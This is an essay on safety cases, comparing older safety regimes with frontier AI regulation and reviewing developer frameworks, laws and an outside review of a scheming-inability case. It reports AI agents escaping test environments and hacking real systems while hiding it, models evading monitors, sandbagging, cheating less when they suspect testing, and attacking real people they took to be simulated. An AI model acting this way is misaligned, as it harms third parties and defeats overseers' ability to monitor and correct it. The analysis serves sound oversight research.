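Suppose that an industry has had one disaster every 20 years on average, and then introduces safety cases. Twenty years without a disaster would be weak evidence that safety had improved, because there would be a 37% chance of such a run even if the rate had not changed. It would take 60 years without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Even if safety cases had halved the rate, there would be a 78% chance of at least one disaster in those 60 years.

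In practice, researchers have to estimate the old rate from past accidents. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had halved, using the usual statistical test, they would need about 47 accidents before the change and 24 after it. The time this takes depends on what they count. The frequencies in this table are invented.

| Event | Frequency before the change | Years of data needed before, and again after |
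|---|---|---|
| Disaster | One every 20 years | 940 |
| Serious fire | One a year | 47 |
| Gas leak | 50 a year | About 1 |

Counting leaks is much more practical, but it helps only if fewer leaks mean fewer disasters. Wilkinson warns that the usual workplace injury figures are no guide to the risk of disaster, because companies with few slips and falls can still have explosions. Sujan and colleagues say the chemical industry has been looking for indicators that identify the sites most at risk of a major accident.

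Over 47 years, companies would also replace most of their equipment and probably many of their managers. To isolate the effect of safety cases, researchers need a comparison group that went through the same changes without them, but a law that applies to a whole industry at once leaves no such group.

### Studies that could settle more

Habli and colleagues think it is pointless to ask whether safety cases have any effect. Safety cases cost money that a company could have spent on other safety work, so they must change something, and the change could be for the worse. *Probative Blindness* describes how skilled engineers can work hard on safety activities while their beliefs about safety become less accurate. A useful study would compare safety cases with specific alternatives.

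Their example is aircraft software. One project would write a structured safety case, another would keep a detailed hazard log, and a third would produce the documents required by DO-178C, the usual standard for such software. Researchers would first interview and survey the engineers to find out how well they understood the ways their software could contribute to an accident. They would then count the safety events caused by the software over five years of operation.

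Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference to the software for a conventional aircraft's wheel brakes, but might reduce safety events for an uncrewed aircraft that taxis by itself. They concede that an experiment to test this would be expensive, and that no company is likely to do the same project twice for it. They consider detailed case studies of real projects more practical.

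Testing reviewers would be much cheaper. Researchers could take the evidence for one pump and plant ten flaws in it, such as a missing test for stuck keys. They would randomly assign reviewers to receive either a safety case or the same evidence in a conventional file. Comparing how many flaws each group found would show whether the safety case's argument helped reviewers or made them less vigilant. A third group could receive a list of known risks alongside the safety case, to test whether this counteracts confirmation bias.

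The NHS could run a trial of safety cases with real patients, because most of its systems still lack a full set. Each month, NHS England could help a few hospitals, chosen at random, to write safety cases for their prescribing systems, and compare them with those still waiting. The trial could measure how often prescriptions are written for the wrong patient, since these errors are common enough to count within a year or two. It would need reliable error figures from before the first hospital started, which Liberati and colleagues did not have.

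## Safety cases for general-purpose AI so far

A general-purpose AI model can write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, and its developer cannot list all its uses in advance. Since 2024, researchers have worked out what a safety case for the most capable models, often called frontier AI, might contain, and leading developers have begun to write documents that resemble one. But no law in Britain, the European Union, California or New York requires a developer to have a safety case accepted by a regulator before releasing a model.

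### How the idea reached AI

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) presents the safety case as a method used in six British industries, citing Sujan and colleagues. Researchers and a Californian bill had already called for developers to show that their models were safe, but had not specified what form the evidence should take.

The case Clymer and colleagues propose covers only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage, much as British offshore cases cover only major accidents. The developer first describes the whole system, including the people and software that oversee the models, and lists the outcomes it must prevent. It then argues that no part of the system is likely to cause one, alone or in combination with other parts. Clymer and colleagues describe four types of argument, which the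 table applies to the danger that a model helps somebody make a biological weapon.

| Type of argument | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot give useful help, even after training meant to bring out the skill |
| Control | The model could help, but monitoring and other restrictions would stop it |
| Trustworthiness | The model could help, but reliably refuses, even in situations nobody tested |
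| Deference | AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the model safe |

They expected developers to move down this list as models became more capable, because they can no longer argue that a model is incapable of harm once it has dangerous skills. None of their example arguments got full marks for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful AI. They also wanted regulators to review each safety case alongside a "risk case", which would argue that the AI is dangerous. Haddon-Cave had used the term differently, as a new name for the safety case itself.

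Later that year, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed using safety cases both inside companies and in regulation. In a company, one team would write the case, another would review it, and senior managers would decide whether to train or release the model. Governments could begin by requiring developers to submit cases without taking power to block a release, which would give officials practice in reading them. Regulators could later use the cases to judge whether a developer had done enough about its risks, and turn the best methods into fixed rules for later models of similar capability. Buhl and colleagues urged developers to start writing safety cases immediately, but advised decision-makers not to rely on them until the methods were more robust.

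They oversimplify the British precedents when they write that a regulator must approve the safety case before nuclear sites, onshore and offshore petrochemical installations and railway operators can get a licence. This is broadly right for nuclear sites and offshore platforms. But the regulator of a chemical plant only gives its conclusions on the safety report, and Britain replaced railway safety cases with certificates in 2006.

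The two papers also illustrate how unsettled the acceptable level of risk was. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during a deployment. In Buhl and colleagues' example, even a 1 in 10 million chance per year of killing at least 1,000 people is unacceptable. For a one-year deployment, the first limit is 10,000 times higher.

The British government's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, took up the research in August 2024. *Safety cases at AISI* announced plans to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed, focusing on the risk of losing control of them. In November the institute published a template for one part of a safety case, the argument that a model lacks the ability to carry out cyber attacks. It called the template a proof of concept and said a full case would also need to cover matters such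 as safety culture and staff training. The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

Most of this work has kept the original focus on catastrophe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces later research at the institute directly to Clymer and colleagues' framework. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), by Lee, Zhu and colleagues at Australia's national science agency, takes a wider approach. It offers reusable templates for many kinds of AI and applies them to a system that evaluates bids for government contracts.

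### What developers promise and publish

Frontier developers had begun with safety frameworks, which are company policies for identifying dangerous capabilities and deciding what precautions they require. Sixteen companies promised in 2024 to publish one. Four had done so when Buhl and colleagues wrote their paper, and more than 11 frameworks were out by February 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*

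A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one. The safety case also has to justify the framework. If a company's policy is to release any model that scores below a certain mark on a test of biological knowledge, the safety case must show both that the model scored below the mark and why such a model is safe enough.

The three best-known American developers differ in how far they have moved towards safety cases. *All the lab's AI safety plans* compares their 2025 policies and sets out who reviews the most serious risks at each company.

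| Developer | Commitment | Published so far | Review inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels | Risk reports on sabotage by its models | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, for high-risk cases |
| Google DeepMind | Safety case reviews for models that reach its critical capability levels | A case that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming | Company safety councils |
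| OpenAI | Structured safety documentation for frontier training, with a framework still in preparation | Early guidelines for such documents | Safety Advisory Group, reporting to company leaders and a board committee |

Anthropic has let METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine the reasoning in its sabotage risk reports. METR reviewed a pilot report in October 2025 and a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026.

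*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. This is earlier than most others propose. The paper describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". That summer, during an internal OpenAI evaluation, AI agents escaped from a test environment, hacked into the company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done, according to Rough (2026) in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. The incident shows why requiring a safety case only at release may be too late, since the safety case would not yet have existed when the agents escaped.

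Each of the three companies writes its own safety argument, chooses the standard it must meet and decides whether to release the system. A critical outside review may embarrass the company, but it does not stop a release, whereas an offshore platform cannot operate if the regulator refuses its safety case.

### What the law asks for

The European Union comes closest to requiring a safety case. Its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold, so it amounts to a claim, an argument and a statement of scope.

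But the provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the model can go on sale without the EU AI Office's approval. Once a model is on sale, the office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, powers it has had since 2 August 2026, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Britain regulates established chemical plants in a similar way, letting them keep running unless the regulator intervenes. Martino Lena objects that providers still do not have to disclose their definition of "safe" or the point at which they stopped testing as decisions they made, and proposes a public classification of such decisions.

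California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined, much as British train companies used to commit an offence if they departed from their accepted safety cases. Unlike those companies, a Californian developer doesn't need anyone to accept its framework, so it can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

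The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California law, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws could produce useful evidence for a safety case, but none requires the developer to argue that a particular model is safe enough.

| | Main documents | Must the developer argue that the risk is acceptable? | Does release wait for a regulator's acceptance? |
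|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Framework and model report | Yes, if it has signed the code | No |
| California, SB 53 | Framework and summary of risk assessment | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Framework and incident reports | No | No |
| Britain | None specific to general-purpose AI | No | No |

Companies have begun to address several of these regimes in a single document. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices match both the Californian law and the European code. It covers the company's released models and, in some cases, models used internally that might evade human oversight.

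Britain has safety case rules for AI in some settings, including military equipment and pilot schemes for driverless cars, but none for general-purpose models as such. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Rough reports that the government had not introduced that legislation by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given it powers to make some regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used them. In April, Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, told Parliament that regulators should deal with nearly all AI at the point of use. By September, he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

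*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British arrangements for AI, including the lack of safety evidence before release, of independent verification and of any power to halt deployment. The AI Security Institute depends on developers' voluntary cooperation and is not a regulator. The committee suggests five approaches that may be needed together, one of which is a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Judging by the Health and Safety at Work Act, such a duty would not by itself produce safety cases, because the requirement to write one came from separate regulations and licences.

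### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind's published case concerns "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. It argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way when used inside the company. The argument has two steps:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming AI would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances that it can act on.
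- Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If the first step is right, it is enough to show that one of the two abilities is missing. This is an inability argument, the first of the four types.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers tested the argument, working about one day a week for three months. The developer clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them. Each reviewer first read the case alone. The team then checked its logic, worked out how the model might cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three "counter-cases" arguing that the original did not justify deployment. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to develop, so their favourable view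 of the method is not independent.

The reviewers began with what the case left unclear. It did not define "severe harm", so they chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether the case covered only the model or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it. "Internal deployment" might mean use by a few research teams or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run Search and Android. They also did not know whether anyone had used the case to decide on deployment or whether it was only research.

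That last uncertainty affects how harshly to judge it. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision and criticised it for lacking a system model and other supporting engineering documents. A company would need these to deploy a dangerous system responsibly, but a research paper would not normally include all of them.

The reviewers' most serious finding concerns the first step of DeepMind's argument, which was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers cited two accidents in which people with access to a powerful system caused severe harm without stealth because its ordinary controls failed. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012,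 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so the CrowdStrike outage is the stronger example. Both incidents were accidents, and DeepMind could narrow its premise to deliberate harm. The narrower premise would still be open to doubt, because an AI might need only enough stealth to make one harmful change look like an honest mistake.

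The second step depends on tests of particular tasks. The reviewers thought the results moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly. The tests of situational awareness recorded what the model did, so they could not distinguish a model that failed to understand its situation from one that understood and chose not to act. The case may also soon stop being valid, since it relies on the model lacking certain abilities and developers are working to improve some of them.

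Barrett and colleagues nevertheless praised the case as unusually explicit, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. DeepMind's openness made the criticism possible: it had published its argument and tests, and had itself listed several objections. The reviewers recommended that developers should:

- state which decision the case supports, and define the harm, the system and the setting
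- provide a hazard log, an analysis of how harm could arise and an assessment of the remaining risk
- identify the weakest parts of the argument and the changes that would invalidate it
- support test results with evidence about the company's processes, oversight and safety culture
- publish as much as possible, and show confidential evidence to trusted reviewers
- answer reviewers' challenges over several rounds

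They advised reviewers to analyse the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis, and to try to show that the system is unsafe, as Leveson recommends. With closer contact, they might have returned the case early and asked for the missing information before examining the rest.

The single round took about four person-months, which is little work for a large developer. Speed is the harder problem. The review is dated April 2026, ten months after the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card it examined, and the reviewers left open whether the work could keep up with companies' model releases.

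## Which parts carry over to AI regulation

A safety case regime has several parts: a company that must argue that its system is safe, a standard of acceptable risk, a list of hazards, evidence, a reviewer and a penalty. A government could adopt some of these for general-purpose AI without the others. Some suit AI well, but others depend on conditions that AI does not yet meet.

### When an argument is better than a rule

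Buhl and colleagues set out the conditions under which a regulator should prefer safety cases to specific rules. The table shows their view of frontier AI alongside examples from the older industries.

| Condition that favours safety cases | Does it hold for frontier AI? | Older comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Experts cannot say which precise actions make the product safe | Likely: models are new, varied and poorly understood | True of a new control centre, less so of an airliner |
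| Companies know much more than the regulator | Likely, though some governments have set up expert institutes | Network Rail knows its own systems best |
| The activity is very risky | Possible: experts disagree | True of nuclear sites |
| The requirement covers few companies | Likely for now | True of air traffic providers, not of drone operators |
| Those companies can afford the work | Likely | True of Network Rail, not of a small heritage railway |

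They add that safety cases are the better choice where rules are slow to change. They conclude that a regulator should use safety cases to judge the release of frontier models, with specific rules for the dangers it understands well. The drawbacks are that outsiders may not be able to read the cases and decisions depend on the reviewer's judgement. A regulator that never has to write rules may also come to rely on companies for its knowledge.

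The number of companies is the condition most likely to change. The CAA's experience with drones suggests that a fixed grading scheme would work better if hundreds of firms could build dangerous models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York object to a proposal to turn AI safety arguments into standards, because safety cases exist to allow flexibility. But the CAA did much the same for drones once it had many similar flights to compare.

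### The burden of proof

Buhl and colleagues propose treating an AI system as unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe, much as an offshore platform may not operate until the regulator accepts its safety case. They would apply this rule even to future models for which nobody yet knows how to make the argument.

The usual reason for putting the burden of proof on the company applies strongly to AI, since the developer holds the model, the training records and most of the test results. But a developer often has to show that a model lacks an ability or a hidden aim, which is harder than showing that a pipe can withstand a certain pressure. If no developer can show this, requiring proof amounts to a ban. Some people would welcome that for the most dangerous systems. Others would object that a ban can move risk elsewhere, as grounding the Chinooks moved it to other crews.

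The regulator must also be able to check the proof. Apollo Research (2026), a safety lab, warns that governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control unless they can examine models' internal workings. ONR already expects nuclear companies to make reasonable efforts to obtain the source code of the software they buy. A similar duty for AI would require the developer to give the reviewer access to the model's internal workings.

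### Can ALARP cope with catastrophe?

Feakins and colleagues note that if releasing a model carried even a negligible chance of human extinction, a risk assessment would have to treat the severity as infinite. They think ALARP eases the problem, because a company may stop adding precautions when the next one would be grossly disproportionate. But if infinite severity is taken literally, no precaution that makes extinction less likely is grossly disproportionate, whatever it costs, so the company could never stop adding them.

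If each death averted has a finite value, whether a developer must take a precaution can depend heavily on the estimated reduction in risk. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and slightly reduces the chance of an event that would kill all eight billion people. At £2 million per death averted, a reduction of 1 in 10 million is worth £1.6 billion, so the developer must pay. A reduction of 1 in a billion is worth only £16 million, so the developer can refuse even if it must spend up to ten times the benefit. Nobody can estimate such probabilities closely enough to tell these two cases apart.

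The sacrifice a precaution requires is uncertain too. If a precaution delays a release by a month, the developer might count lost revenue and postponed medical discoveries. A critic might say that little is lost, because a rival sells a similar model. *Edwards* is of limited help because the mine owner in that case was weighing its own money, time and trouble. Many of the people at risk from a frontier model also live in countries with no say in its release.

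British practice sets the upper limit on risk separately from ALARP, and Buhl and colleagues describe the same three regions of risk as a possible model for AI. A government would have to set the upper limit for catastrophic risk openly, as a political decision. Below that limit, ALARP could still usefully require a developer to adopt a cheap safeguard or explain why not.

Most ALARP decisions also rest on recognised good practice, and AI has little of it. Developers grade their models by dangerous capability, but each company writes its own scale. Feakins and colleagues suggest industry standards comparable to safety integrity levels, but acknowledge long-standing doubts about those levels.

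### One system in one setting

A safety case for an infusion pump can name its users and the ward where they work, but a general-purpose model may help both a child with homework and an engineer with a power grid. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every scenario separately. They suggest that developers may have to write safety cases for particular applications instead of for general release, although developers have a commercial interest in keeping the scope wide.

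AI regulation could divide the work as the NHS does, with the model's developer writing one safety case and the organisation using the model writing another. If a bank lets a model answer its customers, the developer would show how reliably the model resists malicious instructions, and the bank would show that the model cannot move money without a check. The developer would have to tell the bank which safeguards it expected the bank to provide. The bank's case would not cover somebody who seeks help with a weapon through an ordinary account with the developer, so that danger would remain the developer's responsibility. Dividing the work also does not ensure that both cases are written, since NHS organisations have both for only 17% of their systems.

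The setting stated in a safety case can also be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A safety case might list "no internet access" as context, and somebody would have to check that this was true as well as checking that the argument followed from it.

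### Hazards that have not happened yet

The FDA based its hazard tables on thousands of reports about pumps already in use. AI developers are only beginning to build such a record, and incidents are hard to find. Anthropic's initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the four intrusions. The company found the fourth, which dated from January 2026, only in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The search was thorough, but it relied on Claude to judge the behaviour of models from the same family.

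Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents were disclosed.

A list of dangers drawn from past incidents will miss new ones that more capable models bring. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* suggests one such danger, that a model might weaken a company's safeguards and leave its successor to exploit the damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a separate claim that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient. This claim is similar to the FDA's "confidence case", though pump makers can check theirs against decades of pump failures.

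Somebody must also decide which harms an AI safety case should cover. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal is a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, or also when it makes a model flatter users in ways that harm them psychologically. British offshore safety cases leave out everyday injuries, which other safety law covers. If AI safety cases deal only with catastrophe, regulators will need another way to address lesser harms.

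### Tests that the system can recognise

Statistical testing assumes that the tests match real use. An AI model can sometimes tell a test from real use, whereas a reactor's shutdown computer cannot tell a realistic test signal from an emergency. In 96% of runs in the AI Security Institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese press account of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

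Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, and the model passes 2,995 tests. If it behaved well in 96% of them because it suspected it was being tested, only about 120 tests are informative. Passing 120 tests rules out failure rates above about 2.5%, which is 25 times the target. This is a pessimistic case, because a model may consider the possibility of a test without changing its behaviour.

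Sometimes the behaviour does change. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

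Test awareness can also make results look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the description was correct. A regulator therefore cannot correct for test awareness by adding a fixed safety margin, because it does not know whether awareness made the results look better or worse.

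A developer could instead argue that monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. The AI Security Institute tested that too, and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties monitors depend on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

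One of those properties is that models write down their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has nothing to read in such cases.

The institute also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without alerting a monitor that checked only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most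 complex actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Testing still has value despite these results. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which the model tried to attack real people during one of the institute's tests. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that the situation is not real. A good result deserves less weight, since a model could behave well only because it has recognised the test.

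Researchers can also look inside the model. Anthropic analysed internal signals and found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company hardly estimates how the behaviour changed, or in which direction. A reviewer needs that estimate to decide how far to trust the audit. ONR's two-legged approach would carry over here as the principle that a safety case should not rest only on tests of the finished model.

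### A case for the whole life of the system

Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that developers usually make an AI safety case after building the model, to justify releasing it. In older industries, the case begins with the design and continues until the equipment leaves service. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests such as bird strikes are only one step in the argument. An AI case often amounts to a report that the developer looked for serious problems in the finished model and found none.

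They want the safety case to influence earlier decisions. A developer might change its training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or consider, before building a new design, whether the model's reasoning would be harder to read. After release, the developer would keep checking the model until it was withdrawn. They also reject the suggestion that arguments about a company's safety culture matter only for less capable systems, because a more capable system does more damage when the company is careless.

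Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers who borrow the name "safety case" but not these methods cannot cite the older industries as a reason to use safety cases. The point is fair, although Habli has acknowledged elsewhere that there is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents in those industries.

Their example starts from the claim that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophe. It covers two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. For each hazard, it sets out controls during development, at release and afterwards. For weapons, the developer trains the model to refuse requests for help, adds safeguards for requests that get through, and records who accepts the remaining risk. The evidence comes from published research on various systems, so the example shows how to organise a safety case but not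 whether any real model would pass.

Buhl and colleagues partly anticipated the criticism. They call the safety case a living document, which the developer should draft during training and revise after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but find the discussion too brief. OpenAI has since proposed requiring safety documentation before some training runs continue, and Anthropic bases part of the argument in its August report on how it trained its models.

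A harder problem is that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, whereas engineers can calculate the strength of a turbine blade from its design. A safety case for the whole life of an AI system will therefore contain weaker design evidence than one for an engine. It can provide more evidence about decisions whose effects the developer controls, such as who may use the model and which other systems it can reach.

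Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues on its blog that writing safety cases would distort researchers' judgement by putting them in "the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". Haddon-Cave and Leveson said much the same about older safety cases. A commenter on the post doubted that renaming the safety case a risk report would make its writers more candid about extreme dangers. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so the objection applies mainly to the AI version.

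Some testimony also suggests that writing a case helps. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes an expert who thought of using several AI models whose faults are unlikely to coincide only because of an attempt to work out a comprehensive case. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured either for AI. The distortion should do less harm if different people write and judge the case and the judges see the raw evidence. For Nimrod, separate organisations wrote and reviewed the case, but the reviewers did not read the reports.

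### Reviewing a model before the next one arrives

Britain already has much of the expertise it would need. The AI Security Institute describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. It tests leading models before and after release, and the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute works with developers to strengthen their safeguards. But it cannot require access or stop a release. If ministers gave it those powers, it would have to judge companies whose cooperation its research depends on, much as Railtrack judged its own customers.

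A shortage of staff does not clearly favour either rules or safety cases. Buhl and colleagues point out that rules take expertise to write, while safety cases take expertise to review. Independent tests, like the spot tests in the driverless car pilots, would help. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. Such a review may catch errors with little effort, but Claude cannot be the independent assessor because it is the product under assessment.

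Time is a tighter constraint. British nuclear operators usually review their safety cases every ten years, and offshore operators at least every five. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and the model's successor was out by 11 November, when *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the new card. The outside review of DeepMind's case took three months, longer than the gap between those two models. Smaller updates can follow within weeks.

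Buhl and colleagues suggest building a margin into the safety case. Their sketch allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, plus some additional training, and requires a new case once the model exceeds those limits. New ways of defeating the safeguards could also trigger a revision. This approach resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan.

For a substantially new model, the developer can reuse the structure of its safety argument but not the old test results. A pump maker that changes its keypad software may be able to show that the motor check is unaffected, but retraining can alter almost any of a model's behaviours. Anthropic lists sudden changes in abilities and tendencies as a limitation of its risk report. A regulator would therefore need tests it can repeat quickly, and the power to delay a release when the results raise questions that take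 longer to answer.

### Legal force

A licence, a product clearance or a contract can make a safety case mandatory. Licences give the regulator the most control, but they work best when the activity has a fixed location. An oil platform in British waters cannot operate from somewhere else, whereas a company can run an AI model abroad, and users can download some models and run them at home. Britain could still refuse to let companies sell a model to British customers until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

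Other government departments could copy the Ministry of Defence by requiring safety cases in their contracts for AI systems, which would need no new AI law. The Chinook Mk3 purchase shows that they would have to specify the required evidence before signing.

Buhl and colleagues mention liability as another option. After an accident, a safety case could help show whether the developer had been negligent. This would give the developer a reason to do the work properly, but also to avoid writing down its doubts. A regulator could reduce that problem by penalising concealment more heavily than honest uncertainty, as the Automated Vehicles Act does by making it a crime to withhold safety information.

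Professional standards can spread without legislation, as ISO 26262 did among car makers. Feakins and colleagues hope that standards bodies will play a similar role for frontier AI. Many early safety cases for cars were bulky collections of documents, which suggests that a standard should define what makes a safety argument acceptable as well as require one.

### The FDA's narrower model

The FDA started with one troublesome product and left the rest of its approval system in place. An AI regulator could begin the same way, perhaps with AI agents that can run code and reach the internet.

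| FDA practice for pumps | Possible version for AI agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one product class with a record of problems | Cover agents above a set level of capability and access | One model may support thousands of different agents |
| Publish tables of known hazards | List causes such as a test environment left open to the internet, or an agent that mistakes real people for simulated ones | The record of incidents is short |
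| Meet makers before they apply | Agree on the evidence before the developer finishes training | The regulator needs technical staff and early access |
| Compare the argument with reports from the field | Check claims about monitoring against logs of undetected misbehaviour | Developers hold the logs and may miss incidents |

The narrow scope would let reviewers see the same hazards repeatedly and learn what a good answer looks like. Developers could describe a more specific system and setting than "a general-purpose model". The comparison with field reports would give the regulator evidence from outside the test environment, where a model is less likely to detect signs of a test. The Californian and European laws already require developers to report some serious incidents.

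The regulator would still need something like the FDA's power to refuse clearance. Without it, an AI developer could ignore the hazard tables and skip the meetings. But refusing clearance would come too late to prevent dangers that arise before release, such as the Hugging Face intrusion.
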